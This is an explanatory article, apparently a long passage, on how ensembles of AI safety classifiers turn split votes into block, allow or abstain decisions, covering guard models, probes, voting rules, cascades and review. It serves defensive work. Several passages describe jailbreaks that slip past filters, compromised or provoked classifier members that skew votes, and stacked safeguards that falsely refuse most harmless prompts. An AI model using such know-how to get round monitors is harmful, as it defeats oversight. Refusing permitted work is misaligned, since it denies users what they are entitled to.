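# How ensembles of safety classifiers handle disagreement between their members

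## What a safety classifier ensemble does and what disagreement means

A safety classifier is a program that judges whether a piece of text, or an action an AI system is about to take, is harmful. Companies that run large language models use these classifiers as filters. One may check the user's prompt before the model answers, and another may check the answer before the user receives it. An ensemble is a group of classifiers, called members, that each judge the same item. A member flags an item when it judges the item harmful. Disagreement, or a split vote, occurs when at least one member flags an item and at least one does not. The system's operator therefore needs a disagreement policy, a fixed rule that turns a split vote into a decision to block, allow or abstain.

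### What a member takes in and returns

Classifiers differ first in how much of an exchange they receive. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, separates checks on the prompt from checks on the response, which can run on the whole response or on each token (a word or word fragment) as the model produces it. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) tested classifiers with and without the response and found that almost all of the best classifier's performance came from the response. The response matters because a prompt that looks dangerous may lead to a refusal. Two members that receive different parts of the same exchange can therefore disagree even when both work as designed.

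Most members belong to one of three kinds. A trained guard model is a language model fine-tuned for moderation. The guard in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), for example, takes in a task description, a safety policy, a list of harm categories, the dialogue and a required output format. It returns "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", along with a harm category and, when it judges a response, whether the assistant refused. A prompted language model is a general-purpose model that does the same job without special training. The operator sends it written instructions followed by the item to classify, then reads the verdict from its reply.

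The third kind is the probe, a small model that developers train on the internal activations of the monitored model, which are the numbers that model computes as it processes text. The monitored model computes these anyway, so a probe costs very little to run. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compared probes with prompted Gemini models at detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, and reported that the probes cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as the language models.

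A probe returns a score, which becomes a verdict only when someone sets a threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful items but also blocks more harmless ones. The best threshold can also depend on the material. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) applied a threshold taken from broad test data to harmful and harmless requests on matching topics, and a probe on a Llama model blocked 69 of the 70 harmless requests. Some classifiers don't expose a score, so an ensemble can combine only their verdicts. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark of 19 guardrails, left out score-based metrics because many commercial services don't provide scores.

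### Errors, base rate and coverage

An ensemble can do three things with an item, and the item is either harmful or harmless, which gives six outcomes.

| True class | Block | Allow | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | correct block | miss | no verdict |
| Harmless | false positive | correct pass | no verdict |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the system blocks, and the miss rate is the share of harmful items that it allows. For a single member, a false positive is a harmless item that it flags, and a miss is a harmful item that it does not flag. The base rate is the share of all items that are harmful. It is not part of either error rate, but it determines how many errors of each kind an operator will see.

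An ensemble abstains when it gives no verdict and passes the item on to a human reviewer, a stronger model or a default action. Coverage is the share of items it decides. *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (2026) formalizes abstention with two rules, one marking items that could belong to the first class and the other marking items that could belong to the second. The procedure abstains on every item that both rules mark. Each class has its own limit on errors, which suits safety work because a miss and a false positive are rarely equally harmful.

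### How far single guards differ

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) tested 14 guards on 79,331 samples, 54.7% of them harmful, in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*. They ranked the guards by recall, the share of harmful samples a guard flags. Qwen Guard came first at 84.0%. Llama Guard reached 33.3%, GPT-OSS Safeguard 24.9%, and MetaHateBERT, a small classifier for hate speech, 15.8%. Size did not explain the order, since Qwen Guard has 4 billion parameters and GPT-OSS Safeguard has 20 billion.

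Part of this spread comes from differences in how strict the guards are. Calculated from the paper's figures for recall and precision (the share of flags that are correct), the false positive rate is about 46% for Qwen Guard and about 7% for GPT-OSS Safeguard. Qwen Guard's lead in recall is also larger because the researchers counted its "controversial" label as a flag. If they had counted that label as safe, Qwen Guard's recall would have fallen to 46.8% and its false positive rate to about 7%. That is still nearly twice the recall of GPT-OSS Safeguard at about the same false positive rate, so the guards also differ in how well they distinguish unsafe content from safe content.

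The absolute numbers warrant some caution because the samples are English prompts without responses, and every harmless one comes from a single dataset, RealToxicityPrompts. The benchmark labels an item from that dataset harmful if its automatic toxicity score exceeds 0.5. Lowering the cut-off to 0.3 raises Qwen Guard's precision from 68.8% to 96.5%, so most of its apparent false positives are borderline items.

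In the same paper, Harsh and colleagues call a guard "conservative" when it rarely flags and so misses harmful content, and they warn that conservative models are dangerous. Two other papers use the word in the opposite sense. In *Harnessing Disagreement*, a study of network intrusion alert triage, McDonnell, Singh and colleagues (2026) use "conservative override" for a rule that takes the more severe label whenever two classifiers differ. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* likewise contrasts "most conservative" with "most permissive". A conservative disagreement policy is conservative in this second sense because it resolves a split vote towards caution, by blocking or abstaining. An operator could apply such a policy to an ensemble of guards that the benchmark calls conservative.

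### Why operators combine several members

No guard in the benchmark was best on every type of harm, and some caught harms that others mostly missed. MD-Judge missed 1.1% of the violent items but 56.9% of the profane ones, while EthicalEye, a much smaller classifier, missed 81.4% of the violent items and 7.7% of the profane ones.

Different kinds of members can complement each other in the same way. Kramár and colleagues tested their selected probe and a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash on jailbreaks, which are rewordings meant to get a harmful request past a model's safeguards. On a set of known jailbreaks, the probe missed 2.4% and Gemini missed 8.7%. On attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, the probe missed 42.5% and Gemini missed 20.7%.

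The classical argument for pooling judgements is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out its modern form. An odd number of voters choose between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter is independently right with the same probability *p*, and *p* is greater than one half, the probability of a correct majority rises towards 1 as the group grows. With *p* = 0.7, the majority of a group of three is right 78.4% of the time: all three voters are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. With eleven voters, the majority is right about 92% of the time.

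Safety classifiers can violate both of the theorem's premises. Four of the 14 guards catch fewer than half of the harmful samples. When *p* is below one half, the theorem's result reverses, so a majority vote of independent, equally weak guards does worse on harmful items than one of them alone.

Members of an ensemble are independent if, among items of the same true class, one member's error does not change the chance that another errs. The definition holds the true class fixed because members can otherwise be correlated without influencing one another. *Jury Theorems*, by Dietrich and Spiekermann, points out that one of the two options is usually easier to recognise than the other. If guilt is easier to detect than innocence, all jurors do better when the defendant is guilty, so their successes are correlated across cases.

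Even this weaker condition is hard to meet. Secret ballots do not guarantee it, because voters who never speak to each other may still rely on the same misleading evidence, and are then likely to make the same mistake. Classifiers that run separately can share errors in the same way, and measurements on real systems show that they often do. The usual measure is the error correlation, φ, which is 0 when two members' errors are independent and 1 when they err on exactly the same items.

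### What a split vote proves, and what a unanimous one does not

Suppose that every item is either harmful or harmless and that every member returns one of those two verdicts. If two members differ, one of them is wrong, but the disagreement does not show which. In an ensemble of three, a two-to-one vote means that either the lone member is wrong or the other two are. To judge which is more likely, an operator needs information from outside the vote, such as each member's error rates and the base rate of harmful items.

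A unanimous vote proves less than a split one, because it looks the same whether all the members are right or all are wrong. Shared errors are harder to detect when there are only two labels. Members that misjudge an item with ten possible labels will often choose different wrong ones, which exposes the error, but with two labels they always agree because there is only one wrong choice. Unanimity may still be good evidence that a verdict is correct, but how good depends on how nearly independent the members' errors are, which the vote itself cannot show.

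In a test well outside content moderation, *Agreement versus Softmax under Spatial Disambiguation* (2026) accepted a model's answer only when nine other saved versions of the model gave the same one. On its harder set of 7,749 queries, this rule accepted 18.4% of answers and raised accuracy from 37.7% to 64.7%, so 35.3% of the unanimous answers were still wrong. Versions of a single model are about as far from independent as members can be, so an ensemble of unrelated classifiers should do better. But in the intrusion alerts that McDonnell and colleagues studied, two classifiers of quite different design agreed on 57.2% of the items that their system got wrong.

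Guards disagree often enough to matter. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) measured agreement between three guards with the statistic κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard scored 0.604 with each other, while Llama Guard scored 0.340 with MD-Judge and 0.301 with Qwen3Guard. κ does not measure accuracy, so MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard may simply share more mistakes.

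Members can also disagree without any of them being in error, because there often isn't one right answer that all of them are trying to give. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* notes that guards follow different safety policies, so two members may disagree even though each applied its own policy correctly. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) examined items on which language models disagreed as annotators and traced the disagreement to three sources, only the first of which is an error in the ordinary sense: plain mistakes, such as letting an unsafe prompt influence the label for a safe response; ambiguous policy; and real differences in values, for instance over informational answers about sex.

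Qwen3Guard's developers used this kind of conflict to identify "controversial" items. They trained a strict and a loose model on one half of their data, had both label the other half, and marked the items on which the two disagreed as controversial. If an operator has fixed a single policy, however, each item has a right answer under that policy, so a split vote means that at least one member is wrong.

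### A running example

Suppose an ensemble of three classifiers screens 10,000 items, of which 100 are harmful, a base rate of 1%. Each classifier has a 5% false positive rate and a 20% miss rate. All of these rates are assumed for illustration.

One member alone would flag 80 of the 100 harmful items. It would also flag 5% of the 9,900 harmless items, which is 495. Only 80 of its 575 flags, or 14%, would be correct. If 54.7% of items were harmful, as in the benchmark, about 95% of its flags would be correct at the same error rates. Precision on a test set that is about half harmful is therefore a poor guide to precision on ordinary traffic.

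How often the three members split depends on how much their errors overlap, as well as on their error rates. Each member misses 20 harmful items. If all three miss the same 20, no harmful item produces a split vote, and no disagreement policy can recover any of the misses. If no two members miss the same item, 60 of the 100 harmful items produce a split vote, and every harmful item in the stream gets at least one flag.

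## Rules for deciding a split vote and their false positives and misses

The simplest disagreement policies count flags and, unlike policies that can abstain, decide every item. An any-flag rule blocks an item if at least one member flags it, a majority rule blocks it if more than half of the members do, and a unanimous-flag rule blocks it only if all of them do. These are all cases of a *k*-of-*n* rule, which blocks an item when at least *k* of the *n* members flag it. As *k* rises, the rule blocks fewer items or the same number, so the false positive rate falls or stays the same and the miss rate rises or stays the same.

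### Counting flags

Suppose that each of *n* members has false positive rate *a* and miss rate *b*, and that their errors are independent. The probability that exactly *j* members flag a harmless item is then C(*n*, *j*) *a*ʲ (1 − *a*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* members out of *n*. The ensemble blocks the item if *j* is at least *k*, so its error rates are:

- False positive rate = Σ C(*n*, *j*) *a*ʲ (1 − *a*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over *j* from *k* to *n*
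- Miss rate = Σ C(*n*, *j*) (1 − *b*)ʲ *b*ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over *j* from 0 to *k* − 1

The second formula uses 1 − *b* because that is the probability that a member flags a harmful item. For an any-flag rule, the two sums reduce to 1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ and *b*ⁿ. For a unanimous-flag rule, they reduce to *a*ⁿ and 1 − (1 − *b*)ⁿ.

In the running example, *n* is 3, *a* is 0.05 and *b* is 0.2. The any-flag rule has a false positive rate of 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3% and a miss rate of 0.2³ = 0.8%. The majority rule has a false positive rate of 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7% and a miss rate of 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%. The table applies these rates to the stream of 9,900 harmless and 100 harmful items.

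| Rule | False positive rate | Miss rate | Harmless items blocked | Harmful items missed | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member alone | 5% | 20% | 495 | 20 | 14% |
| Any-flag | 14.3% | 0.8% | 1,412 | 0.8 | 7% |
| Majority | 0.7% | 10.4% | 72 | 10.4 | 56% |
| Unanimous-flag | 0.01% | 48.8% | 1.2 | 48.8 | 98% |

The majority rule produces fewer false positives and fewer misses than a single member. Each of the other two rules reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

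Each extra harmful item caught comes with far more false positives as the rule requires fewer flags to block an item. Replacing the unanimous-flag rule with the majority rule catches 38.4 more harmful items and blocks about 71 more harmless ones, or fewer than two for each extra catch. Replacing the majority rule with the any-flag rule catches another 9.6 harmful items and blocks about 1,340 more harmless ones, or about 140 for each extra catch. In this example, the any-flag rule is worth using only if one miss does more damage than 140 false positives. That could be true of instructions for a biological weapon, but it seems unlikely for profanity.

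The same counts give the probability that an item is harmful for each number of flags: about 0.01% with no flags, 0.7% with one, 35% with two and 98% with three. An item with one flag is slightly less likely to be harmful than an average item in the stream, where the base rate is 1%, because two members' failure to flag it is stronger evidence than the one flag.

Real members have unequal error rates, and an any-flag rule's false positive rate is always at least as high as that of its strictest member. Suppose one of the three members were as strict as Qwen Guard was in Harsh and colleagues' benchmark, where its false positive rate was about 46%. The any-flag rule would then block 51% of harmless items. The majority rule's false positive rate would rise to only 4.6%, because a flag from the strict member can't block an item unless another member also flags it.

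### Adding members to an any-flag ensemble

Under an any-flag rule, every new member can block items that the others would have allowed. A majority rule requires more flags as the ensemble grows, so both error rates can fall. The table uses the same error rates as the running example and again assumes independence.

| Members | Any-flag: false positives | Any-flag: misses | Majority: false positives | Majority: misses |
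|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 10.4% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 0.03% | 0.12% | 5.8% |
| 7 | 30.2% | 0.001% | 0.02% | 3.3% |

With 14 members, the any-flag rule would block more than half of all harmless items. Most of the rule's benefit comes from the first few members. In the example stream, going from three members to seven prevents less than one additional miss and blocks about 1,570 more harmless items.

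An operator with five members can use a 2-of-5 rule instead of either of these two rules. Its false positive rate is 2.3% and its miss rate is 0.7%, both lower than those of an any-flag rule over three members. This result assumes that members rarely err together.

Another way to limit false positives is to make each member less strict. To hold a three-member any-flag ensemble at a 5% false positive rate, the operator has to raise each member's threshold until its own false positive rate falls to about 1.7%. Each member then misses more harmful items, so the ensemble's miss rate rises above 0.8% by an amount that depends on how well the members separate harmful items from harmless ones.

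In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) measured how often a large any-flag system refuses harmless prompts. They placed seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open-weight chat model, and let a prompt through only if every safeguard admitted it. The safeguards included a guard model, two probes, two filters on the surface text and a system prompt that encourages refusals. They sent 100 harmless prompts, each written as a counterpart to a harmful one, and counted a false refusal whenever the user got no answer.

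Individually, the safeguards falsely refused between 8% and 39% of the prompts. If their refusals were independent, 81% of the prompts would be refused by at least one safeguard. The measured figure was 60%, because the safeguards refused many of the same prompts. Part of that overlap comes from Vicuna, which refuses 8% of these prompts with no safeguard in place. The two text filters blocked none of the prompts, so all the false refusals measured with them came from Vicuna.

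When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran all seven safeguards together, the false refusal rate reached 83%, and the refused prompts included 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Two of the safeguards change what the model receives or generates, and together they caused refusals that neither caused separately. On a second set of 400 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive refusal, the full system refused 398. These prompts resemble harmful requests, so the false refusal rate should be lower on ordinary traffic. The experiment still shows that an operator who tests the members of an any-flag system separately can underestimate its false refusals if some members change prompts or responses as well as classify them.

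### Majority voting with real judges

The majority rule does well in the binomial table, which assumes that members are equally accurate and independent. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested the rule on real language models in *HeteroGuard*. They drew 5,000 prompts from ten public datasets, of which 30% were benign, 30% malicious, 20% complex and 20% borderline. Five open-weight target models answered each prompt once, and small language models judged whether each answer was harmful.

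The researchers had six such judges, each from a different model family and with 4 to 9 billion parameters. They tested all 20 groups of three on each target and blocked an answer if at least two judges flagged it. For comparison, they applied the same rule to three copies of one judge, Llama-3.1-8B, whose verdicts could differ only because each copy samples its reply with some randomness. They treated the labels from a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, as correct.

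The table gives the false positive rate and recall, which is one minus the miss rate. Figures for the mixed ensembles are medians over the 20 groups.

| Target model | False positives, mixed judges | Recall, mixed judges | False positives, three copies | Recall, three copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 3.5% | 43.6% | 5.4% | 49.6% |
| GLM-4-32B-0414 | 4.7% | 41.4% | 6.4% | 51.4% |
| phi-4 | 2.9% | 21.6% | 3.2% | 30.6% |
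| Qwen3-14B | 10.8% | 49.5% | 4.8% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.9% | 68.2% | 4.8% | 36.6% |

Mixing judges lowered false positives on three targets and raised them on two. Recall moved in the same direction every time, so the mixed ensembles that blocked fewer harmless answers also caught fewer harmful ones. Much of the difference therefore looks like a change in strictness. Chen and colleagues argue that the gain on GLM-4-9B-Chat goes beyond this, because precision also rose, from 43.6% to 52.5%. On Qwen3-14B, though, precision fell from 32.8% to 23.1%.

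The choice of judges matters at least as much as whether they are mixed. On GLM-4-9B-Chat, the middle half of the 20 groups had false positive rates between 1.9% and 5.5%, so about a quarter of the groups did no better than the three copies. On Qwen3-14B, the middle half ran from 5.4% to 18.6%, so at least three quarters did worse than the copies. The paper attributes some of this variation to judges that flag readily. Groups with several of them tend to have higher recall and more false positives, as the majority formula would predict, since any two such judges can block an answer.

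Chen and colleagues computed the median of each measure separately, so the recall and false positive rate in a row may come from different groups of judges. An operator would need each group's results to find a group with a good balance between the two.

The labels also add uncertainty. A separate language model checked 100 of them and agreed on 99, but only nine of those answers were harmful according to either model. Qwen3-235B comes from the same family as one of the judges and two of the targets, so it may make some of the same mistakes.

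HeteroGuard gives clearer evidence that the number of flags is useful information beyond the final verdict. Averaged over groups and targets, answers were more likely to be harmful with each additional flag, and Chen and colleagues describe a sharp increase between one flag and two. They suggest logging answers with one flag, sending those with two for stronger review and reserving the strictest response for three. On four of the five targets, the majority rule alone would have let through more than half of the harmful answers, so the researchers present HeteroGuard as a way to sort answers by risk rather than as a complete guardrail.

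### When a vote is missing

A majority rule also needs a way to handle unusable votes, which occur when a language model replies with something other than a permitted label. HeteroGuard counts such a reply as "safe", so if one of its three judges fails this way, the other two must both flag an answer for the ensemble to block it.

*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which proposes a safety patch for fine-tuned language models, uses three judges to label model responses. It discards invalid votes and takes the majority label when the judges split two to one. If only one valid vote remains, it uses that label. If two valid votes conflict, it uses the larger model's label, following a fixed order that begins with Qwen3.5-27B. Fewer than 0.01% of cases remain undecided.

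How an ensemble treats invalid replies can change its majority rule into a different rule. Suppose one judge returns an invalid reply, a second flags the item and a third does not. HeteroGuard allows the item, while the other procedure follows the larger of the two remaining judges. A conservative operator could count the invalid reply as a flag and block the item. The choice matters little if invalid replies are rare and random, but an attacker who could provoke them would have some control over the vote.

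### A simulation of four approval policies

Some systems define their policies by the number of approvals needed to allow an item, which reverses the meaning of the familiar names. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (Prifti, De Meo and Provetti, 2026) describes a language for setting rules on software work that people and AI agents share. Validators check each task, and a disagreement policy sets how many must approve before the task may proceed. Under the "any" policy, one approval is enough, so the votes block a task only when every validator objects, as in a unanimous-flag rule. The "unanimous" policy requires every validator to approve, so a single objection blocks the task, as in an any-flag rule.

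The researchers simulated four policies with three validators, running 25,000 trials at each level of validator accuracy from 50% to 100%. The table shows their reported results at 50% accuracy, the least favourable setting.

| Policy name | Approvals needed to allow | Equivalent flag rule | Good tasks refused | Bad tasks allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1 of 3 | unanimous-flag | 52.5% | 10.5% |
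| Majority | 2 of 3 | majority | 64.9% | 6.1% |
| Quorum | 3 of 3 | any-flag | 87.6% | 1.6% |
| Unanimous | 3 of 3 | any-flag | 87.6% | 1.6% |

The quorum policy requires approval from at least 67% of the validators. With three validators, this means all three must approve, as under the unanimous policy, because two out of three is just under 67%. With five validators, the quorum policy requires four approvals, while the unanimous policy requires five. The results come from a corrected version of the software, after early runs exposed a defect that made all four policies behave identically.

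The policies rank in the order the formulas predict, but the gap between them is much smaller than predicted. The "any" policy should refuse a good task only when all three validators object, which coin-flip validators would do 12.5% of the time, but it refused 52.5% of good tasks. The difference arises because validators can return "pass", "warn" or "blocker", and one "blocker" stops a task under every policy. These vetoes account for about 50 of the 52.5 percentage points. A system that gives each member a veto therefore behaves partly like an any-flag ensemble, whatever its stated policy.

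Prifti and colleagues also simulated validators that ignore the task and always return the same verdict. With five validators, one that always issued a "blocker" stopped every good task under all four policies. Validators that always approved did less damage. In this test, the honest validators were right 70% of the time. Under the unanimous policy, the share of bad tasks allowed stayed below 1% until three of the five validators were compromised, and was 14.8% even with four compromised. The "any" policy began allowing bad tasks with one compromised validator, but only 0.8% of them. A conservative rule thus protects well against a member that never flags, but not against one that always flags.

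### Averaging scores and taking the more severe label

A majority rule counts flags and ignores how far each score is from the threshold. If three members return scores of 0.95, 0.40 and 0.40 and the threshold is 0.5, only one member flags the item, so a majority rule allows it. The average score is 0.58, so an averaging rule blocks it. With scores of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05, the majority rule blocks the item and the averaging rule allows it. Averaging gives more influence to a confident member, which helps if its confidence is justified. It also requires scores on a comparable scale, since a member that regularly returns extreme values will dominate the average.

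If all members use the same threshold, each flag-counting rule compares one member's score with it. An any-flag rule uses the highest score, a unanimous-flag rule uses the lowest, and a majority rule over three members uses the middle one. An average uses all the scores, and the operator can set its threshold separately from the members' own. Adjusting that threshold allows a gradual trade between false positives and misses, whereas a flag count over three members offers only three settings.

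*Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (Hassan, Ni and colleagues, 2026) introduces BAGEL, a safety filter that uses such a rule. Its nine members are copies of Prompt Guard 2, a classifier with 86 million parameters, each fine-tuned on a different dataset of malicious and harmless prompts. For each new prompt, a small routing model uses features such as length and the share of uppercase letters to pick the member that seems best suited to it. The system then adds four other members at random, averages the five probabilities and blocks the prompt if the average exceeds a threshold.

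Hassan and colleagues chose that threshold to maximise the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, on held-out data. With nine members the threshold was 0.58. On the test prompts, BAGEL with five members had a false positive rate of 6.6% and a miss rate of 9.5%. Averaging all nine members lowered these to about 5.1% and 8.0%. Under an any-flag rule, adding four members could not have lowered the false positive rate.

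Like precision, the F1 score depends on the base rate, and judging from the published figures, slightly more than half of BAGEL's test prompts were malicious. At the same error rates, only about 12% of the prompts it blocked in the running example's stream would be malicious. An operator with such traffic would probably want a higher threshold, even though BAGEL would then miss more malicious prompts. Because BAGEL chooses its members at random, a borderline prompt that it blocks once may also pass when the user sends it again.

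When members return graded labels instead of scores, a policy can keep the more severe one, as McDonnell and colleagues' override does. If the only labels are "safe" and "unsafe", this is the any-flag rule. With more grades, the any-flag rule applies at each level, so the ensemble calls an item at least "controversial" if any member does, and "unsafe" if any member does. The growth in false positives therefore applies to every grade. If two independent members each wrongly label 5% of harmless items "unsafe", the ensemble does so for 9.75% of them.

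### Cascades

The rules so far apply when every member classifies every item. In a cascade, a first classifier screens everything and passes only the items it flags to a second, which can overrule it. The system blocks an item only if both stages flag it, so a cascade makes the same decisions as a unanimous-flag rule over two members. It uses less compute because the second stage never runs on items that the first stage clears. For the same reason, the second stage cannot catch harmful items that the first stage misses.

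Operators can reduce that loss by making the first stage very strict. Suppose the first stage has a false positive rate of 10% and a miss rate of 2%, and the second has the running example's false positive rate of 5% and miss rate of 20%. If their errors are independent, the cascade has a false positive rate of 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5% and a miss rate of 1 − 0.98 × 0.8 = 21.6%. Compared with the second stage alone, it blocks a tenth as many harmless items, and its miss rate is 1.6 percentage points higher. The second stage examines only about 11% of the traffic.

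Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, studied how little compute the first stage can use. They calculate a cascade's compute as that of the first stage plus *f* times that of the second, where *f* is the share of harmless items that the first stage passes on. If a probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the second stage and passes on 5% of harmless items, the cascade uses 5.1% of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. In their tests on prompts about biological weapons, the best cascades cut compute more than tenfold without a significant loss in performance.

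Some of these cascades did slightly better than the stronger classifier alone. The researchers think this is because the two stages made different errors, so the probe cleared many harmless items that the second stage would have blocked, but few harmful ones that it would have caught. A prompt that the probe confidently scores as harmless never reaches the stronger classifier, and the researchers warn that the advantage may not survive an attacker who adapts to the system.

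Anthropic replaced the any-flag arrangement in its filters with a cascade. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the any-flag version, in which one classifier checked the user's input, another checked the model's output, and either could block. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, that version added 23.7% to compute and 0.38% to refusals of harmless queries.

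*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four later designs. The first keeps separate input and output classifiers. The second replaces them with a single "exchange" classifier, which reads the input and output together. The third is a cascade in which a small exchange classifier passes about 10% of traffic to a larger one. The fourth is the production system, in which a probe screens all traffic and passes on about 5.5%. The last column of the table counts attacks that obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

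| System | Compute cost relative to the first row | Refusals on production traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 attempts |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 attempts |
| Production system | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 attempts |

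The two-stage cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. A newer, more efficient second-stage model accounts for about a factor of three of that reduction, and the cascade itself for roughly a factor of two. The production system reduced compute by a further factor of eight because its first stage is a probe, and Anthropic puts its overhead at about 1% on traffic for Claude Opus 4.0.

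The cascade cannot account for most of the 87% reduction in refusals that Anthropic reports, from 0.38% to 0.05%, because the later version of the any-flag design in the table already refused only 0.073% of queries. The single exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade had almost the same refusal rate, and the production system's was a little higher than either. Thresholds probably explain much of why these rates are so close, since the researchers tuned several of the classifiers to refuse or flag 0.1% of a public set of conversations.

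These refusal rates are also not exactly false positive rates. The paper defines the production system's rate as the share of all queries refused, which would include any correctly refused harmful queries. If harmful queries are rare, the false positive rate cannot be much above 0.05%.

The newer designs did better on security than separate input and output classifiers, but the results aren't enough to rank the newer designs against each other. The production system had the lowest rate of discovered vulnerabilities, but that rate is based on a single discovery, and one more would have raised it above the rates of the exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade.

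The production system also departs from a strict both-must-flag rule. When the probe sends an item to the classifier, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's raw score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Suppose any score above zero counts as a flag, and the probe returns 4 and the classifier −1. The weighted score is 1.75, so the system blocks the item even though the classifier alone would have allowed it. The classifier can still overrule the probe, but only with a sufficiently low score. It cannot catch harmful items that the probe fails to send it.

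## Abstaining on disputed cases

The rules above give a verdict on every split vote. An operator can instead withhold the verdict when members disagree. The simplest such policy allows items that no member flags, blocks items that every member flags, and abstains on the rest, which go to review.

The table applies this three-way policy to the running example, again assuming that the members' errors are independent.

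| Flags | Harmless items | Harmful items | All items | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,488 | 0.8 | 8,489 | allow |
| 1 | 1,340 | 9.6 | 1,350 | abstain |
| 2 | 71 | 38.4 | 109 | abstain |
| 3 | 1.2 | 51.2 | 52 | block |

The three-way policy abstains on about 1,459 items, 48 of them harmful, and decides the other 85.4%. On the items it decides, it makes about two errors, blocking one harmless item and allowing 0.8 harmful ones. The majority rule makes 82 errors on the same stream, but this comparison makes the three-way policy look better than it is, because that policy sends nearly all the difficult items to the review queue.

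Most items in that queue have a single flag, and few of those are harmful. A reviewer would have to read about 141 of them to find one harmful item, compared with fewer than three of the items with two flags. An operator who is short of reviewers could therefore abstain only on items with two flags and allow those with one. The queue then shrinks to about 109 items, 38 of them harmful, and coverage rises to 98.9%, but the ensemble allows about 10 more harmful items that only one member flagged.

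### What happens to items that nobody reviews

Abstaining postpones a decision, so the operator still needs a default for items that are awaiting review or never get reviewed. If nobody reviews anything, blocking by default turns the three-way policy into an any-flag rule, which blocks 1,412 harmless items, while allowing by default turns it into a unanimous-flag rule, which misses 49 harmful ones.

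If reviewers can check only some of the disputed items, the result lies between these extremes, and the order of review can matter a great deal. Suppose reviewers never make mistakes but have time for only 500 of the 1,459 items. If the system allows the items they don't reach, about 32 harmful items get through when reviewers pick at random, but only about 8 when they read the two-flag items first. If the system blocks unreviewed items instead, the order hardly matters because nearly the whole queue is harmless. About 930 harmless items stay blocked when reviewers pick at random, and about 915 when they start with the single-flag items.

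The default also affects how accurate a system appears to be. *Sensor-Free Shockable Rhythm Classification During CPR Using the Existing ECG Channel* (Lim, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier for public defibrillators that decides during chest compressions whether the patient's heart rhythm calls for a shock. When two of its networks disagree, the classifier returns "indeterminate", which the researchers score as "do not shock". The result therefore counts as an error if the patient needed a shock and as a correct decision if not. Excluding these cases would typically raise the reported sensitivity (the share of shockable rhythms the device recognises) and lower the reported specificity (the share of non-shockable rhythms it recognises).

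Commercial defibrillators handle uncertain cases in other ways. According to Lim and colleagues, one algorithm gives no decision in about 30% of clinical analyses, and its published performance covers only the remaining 70%. Another always reaches a decision. If it detects a shockable rhythm during compressions, the device pauses them and analyses a cleaner signal, which happens in 27.7% of analyses. This is a true review because the device gets better evidence before deciding, but it interrupts treatment. The two algorithms' figures are not comparable, and the same problem would arise if one vendor of safety classifiers reported errors on all traffic and another only on the items its system decided.

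### How good the reviewer has to be

Reviewers do make mistakes, and a mediocre reviewer can make the whole arrangement pointless. Suppose the reviewer is a fourth classifier with the same false positive rate *a* and miss rate *b* as the three members, and that its errors are independent of theirs. A harmless item produces a split vote with probability 3*a*(1 − *a*), and the reviewer then wrongly blocks it with probability *a*. Adding the harmless items that all three members flag gives

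False positive rate = 3*a*²(1 − *a*) + *a*³

This equals the false positive rate of the majority rule over three members. The same calculation with *b* in place of *a* gives the majority rule's miss rate. In the running example, the operator would pay for 1,459 reviews and still have the same 72 false positives and 10 misses that a majority vote produces without review.

Review therefore helps only if the reviewer is better than a member on the disputed items. With a reviewer who wrongly blocks 2% of harmless items and misses 5% of harmful ones, the system makes about 29 false positives and 3 misses. These totals assume the reviewer achieves those rates on the disputed items, which are probably harder than average, so a reviewer's accuracy on ordinary traffic likely overstates their accuracy here.

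### When a review is worth its cost

The standard rule for deciding when to abstain is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who published an analysis of the trade-off between errors and rejections in pattern recognition in 1970. The rule compares the expected loss from each action. Let *p* be the probability that an item is harmful, given the members' outputs. Let *M* be the loss from a miss, *F* the loss from a false positive and *R* the loss from a review, and assume for now that reviewers are always right.

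- Allowing the item costs *pM* on average.
- Blocking it costs (1 − *p*)*F* on average.
- Reviewing it costs *R*.

The operator should abstain when *R* is smaller than both of the other costs, which is the case when

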